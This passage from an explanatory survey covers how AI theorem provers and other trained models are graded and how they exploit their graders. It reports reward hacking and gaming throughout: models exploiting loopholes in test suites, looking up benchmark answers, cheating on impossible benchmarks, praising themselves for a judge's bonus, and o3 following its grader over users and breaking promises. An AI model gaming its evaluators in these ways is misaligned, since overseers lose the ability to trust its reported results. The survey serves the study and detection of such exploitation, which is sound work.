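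More recent systems often shorten a proof after finding it. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu et al., 2025) trained language models to simplify Lean proofs, and they shortened machine-written proofs of MiniF2F problems by 87%. Training a prover on the shortened proofs improved it, the reverse of what happened to FLoP, perhaps because most of what the models cut was padding.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much larger example. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had written with Claude, in more than 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later, according to Fukui, a rewritten version proved the same five theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer. People could cut so much so quickly because Lean would have rejected any version missing something essential.

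Rewarding brevity during training needs more care, even if only valid proofs qualify. Suppose an accepted proof earns 1 point and a short accepted proof earns 1.5. A prover that proves 40% of its theorems, none with a short proof, averages 0.4 points. If it learns to shorten all of those proofs, its average rises to 0.6. Without shortening its proofs, it would have to prove 60% of the theorems to reach that average. False proofs earn nothing, but the prover may learn to improve its style instead of proving more theorems, as it would have with the human grader.

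Length also isn't a good measure of what that grader liked. In Lean, one powerful tactic can replace ten readable steps, which makes the proof shorter but less informative to a human reader.

### When a model grades the proof

A learned grader could give partial credit for proofs that nearly work. Ulusan and colleagues tested whether existing models could do this, using 250 pairs of proofs for MiniF2F problems, each with a correct Lean proof and a faulty one. Some faulty proofs differed from a correct proof in a single detail or contained a typical mistake, such as using the wrong assumption. Others were long and sophisticated, had comments defending the bad reasoning, or used Python instead of Lean.

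They tested the models in two ways. In the first, a model scored each proof separately and passed if the correct proof got the higher score. In the second, it saw the two proofs side by side and passed only if it chose the correct one in both orders.

| Model | Scored separately | Side by side, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Selene-1-70B (trained as a judge) | 46.8% | 44.4% |
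| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B (trained to prove theorems) | 36.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (trained to prove theorems) | 13.7% | 9.4% |

Tossing a coin each time would give 25% in the last column. Low scores for separate marking are harder to interpret, because a model that gives both proofs the same mark fails the pair. Still, the best specialised prover did no better than chance at comparing proofs. Training against Lean rewards a model for writing valid proofs, and Ulusan and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way may never learn to find mistakes in someone else's proof.

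Some of the models had habits that a prover could exploit. DeepSeek's prover chose the correct proof 95% of the time when it came first and 10% of the time when it came second, so it was mostly choosing the first proof. The models trained as judges nearly always spotted the Python code, but none of them passed more than 22% of the pairs with a long, sophisticated error, while Claude Opus 4.5 passed 60%.

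The commented proofs are especially relevant because Lean ignores comments, while a model reads them. Claude passed 52% of those pairs, slightly more than the 46% it passed when the fault was a single changed detail. The two sets started from different proofs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comments. Nobody trained a prover against these graders, and stronger models have appeared since.

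A developer who uses Lean to check proofs can limit the harm from a learned grader by using it only to rank failed attempts. The prover might then learn to produce failed attempts that the grader overrates, but Lean would still reject them.

Proof checkers can't verify proofs written in ordinary language. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade language models' answers to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points and the other models less than 5%, although such models did well in contests that ask only for a final number. Some answers ended with a boxed result that the problem hadn't asked for, probably because the models had been trained on final answers. Language models used as graders inflated some scores by a factor of up to 20.

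For *BrokenMath* (2025), the same group altered competition problems into plausible but false statements and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. This is the kind of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured, but it may also have another cause. Nearly every theorem in a textbook or competition is true, so a model can learn to assume that whatever it is asked to prove is provable. A human grader who shares that assumption, or who wrote the false statement by mistake, may approve the resulting proof. Lean never rewards this assumption, because a false statement has no valid proof.

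DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) shows that a learned grader can still support a great deal of progress. DeepSeek first trained a verifier to find faults in written proofs and match experts' marks. The verifier could have earned its reward by giving the right mark for invented reasons, so another model checked whether the faults it named were real. DeepSeek then used the verifier to reward a prover, which also earned reward for assessing its own proofs honestly. As the prover improved and its mistakes became harder to find, DeepSeek used more computation to check difficult proofs and retrained the verifier on the results. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

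Those results make it implausible that the prover had mainly learned the verifier's preferences. They are weaker evidence about proofs longer and harder than competition answers, because the verifier and the experts who trained it might miss the same gaps in them.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by models, some with Lean code. The Xena post reports that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three, none of which had Lean code. That is a small fraction, but a paper is retracted only if somebody finds the mistake.

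### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement expresses what its author meant. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed.

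That slip is harmless in training because no prover can earn a reward for it. Slips that make a theorem easier are dangerous. Suppose someone writes a theorem about every n that is both at least 3 and less than 3. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows and can be proved in a line or two. If 5% of the training statements contain such a slip, a prover can collect 5% of the available reward without learning the intended mathematics, and it will probably find those proofs before the hard ones.

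The risk grows when a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. The checker can verify the proof, but a person still has to compare the statement with the original. If that person tends to miss a dropped condition or a weakened conclusion, the model can earn reward for proving a different statement.

A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, which makes the comparison easier, but it can still be hard if the statement depends on many definitions. According to the Xena post, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library, Mathlib, doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of machine-written code, and Buzzard had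 met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof would exist. This reasoning is weaker if a faulty definition admitted extra groups to the list, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

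In other cases the formal theorem isn't the announced one. Buzzard estimates that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of them claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result, a corollary in the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard thinks it published some formalisations before they were complete. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could still think the code verifies the conjecture rather than the corollary.

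Careful projects divide the work between software and people. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE\** (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code for a theorem from quantum complexity theory. Software confirmed that no step was missing and that the proved theorem matched a target statement. One of the mathematicians behind the original theorem then joined the project team to read the target statement and every definition beneath it, looking for unintended assumptions and weakened conclusions.

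The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. People had written it years earlier without knowing what proof would come, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit the argument. Within a day, the organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib had certified both the statement and the proof. Fukui argues that choosing the formal statement is "now the real review". That fits problems mathematicians have already stated formally, but a new theory may need new definitions, and the people best placed to write them are often the ones offering the proof.

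### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had relied on it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced such a proof in October 2026, with a version in Lean. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its new manuscripts as "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise the assessment of the manuscripts.

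For Yang–Mills, those experts were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The computer check had confirmed that the formal proof established the formal theorem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November, they were still comparing the theorem's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and its formal version with the informal one.

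They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Suppose, in a simpler case, that somebody announces a proof that there are infinitely many primes, but the formal theorem is only that there are infinitely many numbers not divisible by 2 or 3. The theorem is true and Lean will accept its proof, but those numbers include 25, 35 and 49, which aren't prime, so the theorem doesn't establish that there are infinitely many primes.

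OpenAI's submission passed stronger tests that the committee wrote, so the construction was right and the original theorem was too weak to establish it. The committee's account gives no evidence that the model chose an easy theorem to gain credit. But if a model did, its proof would still pass the computer check, and someone who knew the subject would have to notice what was missing.

The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who first had the idea.

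All this took about a month, compared with a day for the Riemann hypothesis. The committee held back the material while it worked, which annoyed many mathematicians. On 5 November, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week, but that the 1,147 written pages would have to wait. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues released everything they still held, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they knew about. They still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, but they think the wider physics community should decide on it.

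### Which theorems matter

When hundreds of machine-written theorems arrive at once, people have to choose which ones to read. A system that invents its own conjectures has to make the same choice, as AM did with its numerical scores for worth, and a proof checker can't make it for either. Gangloff (2026) studied this judgment in *What makes a theorem interesting?* by looking at which theorems mathematicians single out.

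He used three signs of interest in Mathlib. Contributors list the main results at the top of a file, curators link certain theorems from lists of famous ones, and some theorems have names, such as Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff treated each practice as an evaluator *c* with its own weights, and estimated how interesting a theorem *x* was to that evaluator as

I_c(x) = (w₀ + δ_c) · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is a list of measurements of the theorem, such as the lengths of its statement and proof and the range of subjects the proof draws on. All three evaluators share the weights w₀, and δ_c is the difference between one evaluator's weights and w₀.

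He tested the weights by measuring how often they ranked a theorem the evaluator had singled out above one from the same field that the evaluator hadn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column of the table shows how much of the improvement over guessing remains when the individual part is left out and only the common weights are used.

| Sign of interest | Common weights only | With the evaluator's own weights | Improvement kept |
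|---|---|---|---|
| Main result of a file | 0.758 | 0.783 | 91% |
| On a curated list | 0.829 | 0.833 | 99% |
| Has a name | 0.822 | 0.830 | 98% |

Mathematicians' taste in theorems looks largely shared, at least as far as these measurements can show. Gangloff expected different fields to value different things, but weights fitted to a single field did slightly worse than weights fitted to all of them. Individual authors did have their own tastes, which were stable but differed little from the common one. When he split each author's papers into two halves, the author's departures from the common weights agreed across the halves four to six times as well as they did for random papers from the same field.

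He is careful not to call the shared part objective, since people trained in one mathematical culture may have learned to value the same things. So if a prover is rewarded for interesting one mathematician, a second mathematician would probably share most of the tastes it learned from the first.

A language model that rated theorems from their statements alone did slightly worse than the measurements on all three signs of interest. Given the proofs as well, it did about as well as the measurements, and better on the curated lists, apparently because it had learned which results people teach and survey. Combining the model's ratings with the measurements worked better than either alone.

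The common weights favour theorems whose proofs are deep, draw on many subjects and are long relative to the statement. This is compatible with the grader's preference for short proofs, because a mathematician can value a theorem for being hard to prove and still want the shortest proof of it. Gangloff used the weights to predict people's choices and did not train anything to score well on them. A prover rewarded according to them could raise its score by adding unnecessary steps to the proof of a dull theorem, because one of the measurements is the ratio of proof length to statement length. Lean would still accept the padded proof.

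## How can one tell whether a system has learned the task or its evaluator?

A prover that pads dull proofs and a prover that finds deeper theorems can earn the same score from the same evaluator. To tell them apart, a tester has to change something that affects only one of them and see whether the score changes. Pfungst did this with the horse Clever Hans by keeping the answer from the questioner, which would not have affected the performance of a horse that could add. The test of this kind that takes the least work only reorders some problems, and the one that takes the most retrains the model.

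### Shuffle the problems

The tester gives the prover the same problems in their usual order and in several random orders, with the same proved theorems available each time. If the prover solves 70% in the usual order and 55% after shuffling, the usual order accounts for 15 percentage points of its score. When some problems build on others, the tester can shuffle only the unrelated ones.

Shuffling the problems can't show whether a prover is exploiting the grader's preferences, because a prover that writes to please the grader will do so in any order. Shuffling also doesn't change which problems are included. If one person chose them all and never included a false statement, a prover could assume every statement is true and still pass. Detecting this requires problems from another source.

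The order of answers can also affect graders. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) has language models compare two answers, then swaps the answers' positions without changing their wording. A judge that changes its choice was responding to position. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends randomising the order for human raters and having them judge some items twice, because people's scores for identical content in the PRISM dataset ranged from one end of the scale to the other. Without the repeats, a tester could mistake a rater's inconsistency for a preference.

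### Change the presentation, then the correctness

Rewriting answers takes a little more work. The tester writes an elegant and a plain version of each correct proof and compares how often the grader approves each version. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers this way because simple correlations can fail to separate the effects of features such as length and jargon. But rewriting can change more than the style. A shortened proof may lose a step, so somebody has to confirm that both versions are still correct.

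The strictest version of the test keeps the answer the same and changes only its context. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical answers under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The reward model systematically gave higher scores under the white and male prompts, a difference that the quality of the answers can't explain. A prover's designer could also submit the same proof under a famous name and under an unknown name, and compare the grades.

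These tests measure the evaluator's tastes. To tell whether the policy has learned them, the tester also has to measure how the policy's output changed during training. For the grader in the earlier approval table, elegance raises a proof's approval by 40 points on average when half the proofs are correct. If the share of elegant proofs rose from 50% to 90% during training, that change alone would raise average approval by 16 points (0.4 × 40).

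The reverse test holds presentation fixed and varies correctness. The tester copies a correct proof and plants an error in the copy, such as a wrong sign or a missing condition, without changing the length or layout. If the grader approves both versions equally often, approval is no evidence that a proof is free of that kind of error.

*RM-Bench* (2024), a test for reward models, combines the two. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the test pairs a correct answer with a wrong one and writes each in three styles, from plain to long and heavily formatted, which gives nine pairings. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairings, and the wrong answer has it in the hard ones. A reward model that scored answers only on content would do well on both. On the hard pairings, even the best reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing.

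A grader can pass the hard version and still be exploitable. The invented grader approves 70% of plain correct proofs and 60% of elegant wrong ones, so it usually ranks them properly, but a prover can still gain a lot by writing elegantly. Planted errors are also limited because the tester chooses them in advance, while a policy in training can drift towards errors that its grader overlooks, as the programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues did. The tester should therefore repeat the test with errors from the trained policy, which someone must first find.

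### Bring in a new rater

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on RLHF, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose ratings trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to match their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the designer cares about.

One way to tell is to train a system on some raters' judgments and test it on others'. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models learned little that was specific to individual raters. But all the raters came from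 the same pool, so the test could not detect habits the whole pool shared. It also didn't test a policy, which training pushes harder to find whatever a particular rater overvalues.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used new raters to follow exploitation as it developed. They trained a language model on medical and science questions, with another language model as its grader. The grader checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and had three stronger models check them. They then calculated

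exploitation rate = new credit that all three rejected / all new credit

with each criterion weighted by its importance. Under a weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. By looking only at new credit, the researchers avoided diluting the result with things that the model could already do.

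These new raters still used the old rubric, so their ratings had the same omissions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, reports that for 78.4% of prompts, judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred the model's answer from before training, even though the stronger grader had supplied the reward. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

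Raters can also favor the same things without having been given the same instructions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in a judge so that they would know what a model could exploit. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus if the answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. The model that learned self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favors some of the same features.

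Some gains persist when the raters change. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language models and a group of human raters all preferred the trained policy to the original. By majority vote, the human raters preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. This makes it unlikely that the policy had only learned one judge's quirks, although the human raters were not experts and the test was small.

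### Compare with ground truth

How much of a gain is real can be checked with a measure that no rater influences, such as a proof checker, a list of known answers or a full set of tests for a program. This measure doesn't show where the rest of the gain came from, so it is most useful alongside a new rater.

Models can game automatic checks too. NIST reports that the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. One safeguard is to include tasks that nobody can do honestly, such as asking a prover to prove a false theorem. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which models could pass only by cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases.

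The following invented results show how the measures fit together. A tester gives the prover 200 problems before training and 200 different ones afterwards.

| Measure | Before | After | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by the original rater | 55% | 75% | 20 points | 4.7 points |
| Approval by a new rater | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 4.9 points |
| Correct proofs | 50% | 52% | 2 points | 5.0 points |

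Only 5 of the 20 points appear in the new rater's scores, so the other 15 come from the first rater's own tastes. If a point of correctness is worth a point of approval, 2 of those 5 points come from performance on the task and 3 from tastes that the raters share.

That assumption affects the split. With the grader in the approval table, an extra point of correctness adds only 0.35 to 0.65 points of approval, so the task would account for about 1 point and shared tastes for about 4. The 3 points are also a net figure, so if the new rater dislikes something the first rater likes, the prover may have learned more shared tastes than the figure suggests.

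Chance is a bigger problem. If a share *p* of proofs succeeds before training and a share *q* afterwards, with *n* independent problems each time, then

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n )

The standard error of the gain in correctness is about 5 points, so two standard errors either way cover anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 12. The new rater's 5-point gain is only one standard error from zero, so neither of these gains is distinguishable from no change. The first rater's gain is more than four standard errors from zero. But if the two raters graded different proofs, the 15-point difference between their gains has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so it is only just distinguishable from chance.

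The tester would need about 5,000 problems before training and another 5,000 after for a 2-point gain to equal two standard errors. Even then, a real 2-point gain would reach that threshold only about half the time. Using the same problems both times can require far fewer problems. If training changes the result on 10% of problems, with 6% newly solved and 4% newly failed, about 1,000 are enough.

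### Change what the model believes about its grader

A prover that writes short proofs because it thinks the grader wants them should write longer ones if it comes to believe that the grader now prefers long ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model following its grader in this way. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4 when the researchers asked it for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

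Researchers can detect this behaviour by stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, but they cannot measure it reliably this way, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one sample, GPT-5.5 considered whether a stated preference was a "trap". In one set-up, it favoured the grader over users by 40 points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19 points, but adding a single line to the prompt made both differences slightly negative. Prompting also gave inconsistent results on whether early or late versions of o3 were more responsive to the grader.

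Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. Another set reversed the two. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set of about 9,200 documents. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leadership preferred, but never how a model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

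They set the grader against another party because a single belief would be ambiguous. A model that learns that its grader likes list comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to help users. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them as well. With opposed preferences, the model has to choose. The measure is

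grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions − rate when the other party wants them

If one copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points toward the grader's preference. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users, perhaps because the original model already did. The method also detected the effect of training that rewarded cheating. After Redwood Research trained two models to exploit programming tests, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points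 in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The main experiment compared four versions of o3, from early to late in a training run without safety training. For each version, the researchers made 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style, every pairing of four parties and both directions of each conflict. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation, which served as a control. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap grew during training against all three other parties, though the growth was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so o3 hadn't simply become more responsive to anything it read in the documents.

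The same method showed how far o3's honesty depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. In the promise-breaking test described earlier, the copy of the late version that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, far more often than the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version's rate before it read any documents was close to 87%, so most of the difference came from the second copy's belief that honesty was rewarded. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap between the early version's two copies and a large one between the late version's.

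Later versions also recalled the documents more often in their written reasoning, which might explain some of the growth in the average gap. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly. But on the ten tasks they added to the original four, at most 1.1% of the early version's answers qualified, so this check is weak.

The results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so if a new model shows no gap, the documents may have failed to instil the intended belief. Training on the documents may also change more than that belief, and future models may recognise the documents as planted.

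The test can also miss evaluator exploitation. A prover that writes short proofs out of habit, without any belief about its grader, would show no gap, and neither would Clever Hans. In a forum reply, Højmark and colleagues suggested that the method could be extended to sycophancy but had not explored this.

### Ask the model what a weak evaluator would accept

A model may learn what its evaluator overlooks before it starts to exploit it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for this knowledge in a coding model with 14 billion parameters. The model was rewarded for the share of tests its program passed, but the set of tests was incomplete and had three known loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that tested as equal to anything, including the right answer. A complete set of tests served as ground truth but did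 not affect the reward.

At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed collection of programs and asked three questions about each:

- Does the program solve the task?
- Would a limited evaluator probably accept it?
- Is there a specific way it could pass the evaluator despite failing the task?

The model saw no test results. Two other language models scored its replies from 0 to 5. When the scores were grouped into high and low, people who checked a sample agreed with them 92% of the time.

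The model's replies to the first, second and third questions passed the researchers' threshold at about training steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained exploitation, meaning that at least a quarter of its programs exploited the tests at two checks in a row, began at about step 164. The knowledge therefore came before sustained exploitation in this experiment, although isolated exploits appeared earlier. At step 40, the model used the object that equals anything and seemed to think it had solved the problem. By step 140, it wrote that the trick was not a solution but that the tests would accept it.

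Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of known exploits on which the model gave strong replies to all three questions. The score helped predict how often the model would later exploit the tests. Versions with a high score that exploited the tests in fewer than 5% of their programs reached 37% twenty steps later, while versions with a low score that started at 15% to 30% reached only 25%. A tester who only counted exploits would have expected the opposite result. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been enough either, since it omitted about a third of the loophole knowledge that direct questions brought out.

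The researchers also changed the reward partway through training. When they closed two of the loopholes, the model switched to the third. When they rewarded it with the complete tests instead, exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's score on the three questions hardly changed. After 80 steps they brought back the faulty tests, and sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model's good behaviour under the complete tests therefore did not show that it had forgotten how to exploit the faulty ones.

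A high score does not prove exploitation, because an honest programmer also needs to know what a set of tests would miss, if only to report it. Among the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that the researchers compared, an instruction-trained version of Llama 3 had the highest score but exploited the tests less than the other instruction-trained models did. The experiment concerned gaps in software that the researchers knew about from the start. No one has tested whether the same questions would reveal that a prover had learned a mathematician's taste. The researchers also needed ground truth to choose the exploits for the score.

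### When nobody can check the work and every rater shares the bias

Suppose that no proof checker applies, and that every available mathematician likes elegant proofs and overlooks the same kind of gap. The 20-point example then loses its last row. A new rater can still show that 15 points were specific to the first rater, but we can't tell from the table how much of the other 5 comes from shared taste and how much from better mathematics.

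*Checking the Checkers* describes a similar case. Policies trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict also fooled the separate "gold" judge meant to expose such exploitation, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Anyone who trusted the gold judge would have seen the result as a great success.

Tests that compare a system or a rater with itself still work without an independent verdict on each proof. For example, one can shuffle the names on the proofs between two sessions and have the same grader mark both. If the grader sees each proof under two names and reverses the verdict on 20% of them, one of the two verdicts on each of those proofs must be wrong. At least 10% of all the verdicts are therefore wrong, even if nobody knows which ones. These tests can't detect mistakes the grader makes consistently, such as accepting the same gap in a proof under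 every name.

Planted errors also help, because the tester knows those few proofs are wrong even if nobody can check the rest. If every rater approves a proof of a statement known to be false, they share at least one blind spot. But a tester with the same blind spot may never think to plant that error.

One can also change what the raters see, as Pfungst changed what the questioners knew. Half the raters could read a proof as usual, while the other half saw only its list of claims and had to justify each step themselves. If approval fell from 75% to 55% in the second group, the raters who read the full proof had probably been relying on the prover's wording, even if all of them had done so. The 55% might still overstate the share of sound proofs, and part of the drop might come from sound proofs that the second group could not reconstruct.

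A tester can also look for features that spread through the output as reward rises. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training records for such patterns. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent with no knowledge of the judge flagged all six exploited runs in one experiment. But features that accompany good work are harder to identify as exploits, and a model may find them sooner. In one of Wang and colleagues' two sets of tasks, the model began to exploit a bonus for certain words at step 116, one for a particular format at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. Early in training, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, whereas self-praise appeared less often in good answers.

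The belief test checks whether a prover changes its proofs when it comes to believe that its grader wants something else. If it does, it is following the grader, whether or not other raters share the grader's taste. The test doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the proofs. Such a change would give the designer a reason to distrust approval as evidence, but it would not show which proofs are wrong.

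Whether a mathematical proof is correct doesn't depend on what its evaluator thinks, and a counterexample may expose a bad proof years later. A story, however, may have no quality beyond what readers value in it. In that case, a model that learns readers' taste has learned its task if all of them like the same thing and the designer wanted only to please them.

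## Which changes to training or grading reduce the problem?

If a prover has learned its grader's habits, its designer can change how the prover uses feedback, help the grader find mistakes, use a model as the grader, or add problems with known answers. Each change addresses different habits, and learning systems have exploited most of these changes too.

### Treating feedback as a message

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) describes a learner that treats praise as evidence about what the trainer wants, whereas many learners treat it as a reward to maximize. The learner assumes that the trainer has a particular behaviour in mind and a habitual way of responding. Silence means an action was wrong if the trainer rewards correct actions and ignores wrong ones, but it means the action was correct if the trainer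 only punishes mistakes.

The model has three numbers. ε is the chance that the trainer misjudges an action, μ⁺ is the chance of silence after an action that the trainer thinks is correct, and μ⁻ is the chance of silence after one that the trainer thinks is wrong. This gives

- P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

In the experiments, people taught a cartoon dog to run towards rats that came from four sides of the screen. Suppose all four directions are equally likely to be right at first, ε is 0.1, and the trainer doesn't respond when the dog runs left. The learner's conclusion depends on the kind of trainer it assumes.

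| Assumed trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Chance that left was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Rewards and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 60% |

A learner with the wrong model of its trainer can mistake a silence that means "no" for a probable "yes". Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) warn in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that this can severely harm learning. The learner can avoid the mistake by assuming that the trainer both rewards and punishes, but it then learns nothing from silence.

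In the first experiment, the learner using that cautious assumption got the whole task right in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numerical reward. Since it ignored silence, its advantage must have come from other differences, such as treating feedback as evidence instead of adding it up. In a second experiment, a version that inferred each trainer's strategy from earlier responses got the whole task right in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the cautious version. Both versions took about as long to get three quarters of the task right, because the inferring version needs some explicit feedback before it can tell what a trainer's silence means.

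Feedback strategies also varied between groups. In the first two experiments, whose participants included many dog trainers, people mostly rewarded in 125 of 227 sessions and both rewarded and punished in 93. Paid online workers did both in 446 of 519 sessions. A developer who measured one group and assumed the other behaved the same way would often have misinterpreted a lack of feedback.

This approach corrects for how people respond, but like most reward models, it assumes their mistakes are random. If a grader kept praising the same elegant but faulty argument, the system would learn that the argument was right. The approach should help more with the praise loops that Knox and Stone found, because a learner that uses praise only to infer which action is right isn't trying to increase its total praise, and so gains nothing by repeating a loop. The dog's task couldn't test this because the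 dog's actions didn't affect which rat came next.

### Making solutions easier to check

Another approach is to reward a prover for work that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

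The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It ran in rounds:

- The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The prover received one of two roles. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did.
- The verifier trained again, with the new solutions included.

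Against the grader in the running example, a sneaky prover would soon produce elegant proofs with gaps. A verifier trained on enough of these proofs would learn that elegance is poor evidence of correctness.

Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only on correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

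The verifier also had to be the right size. Training worked when the verifier had itself been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. Better settings might have helped in both cases.

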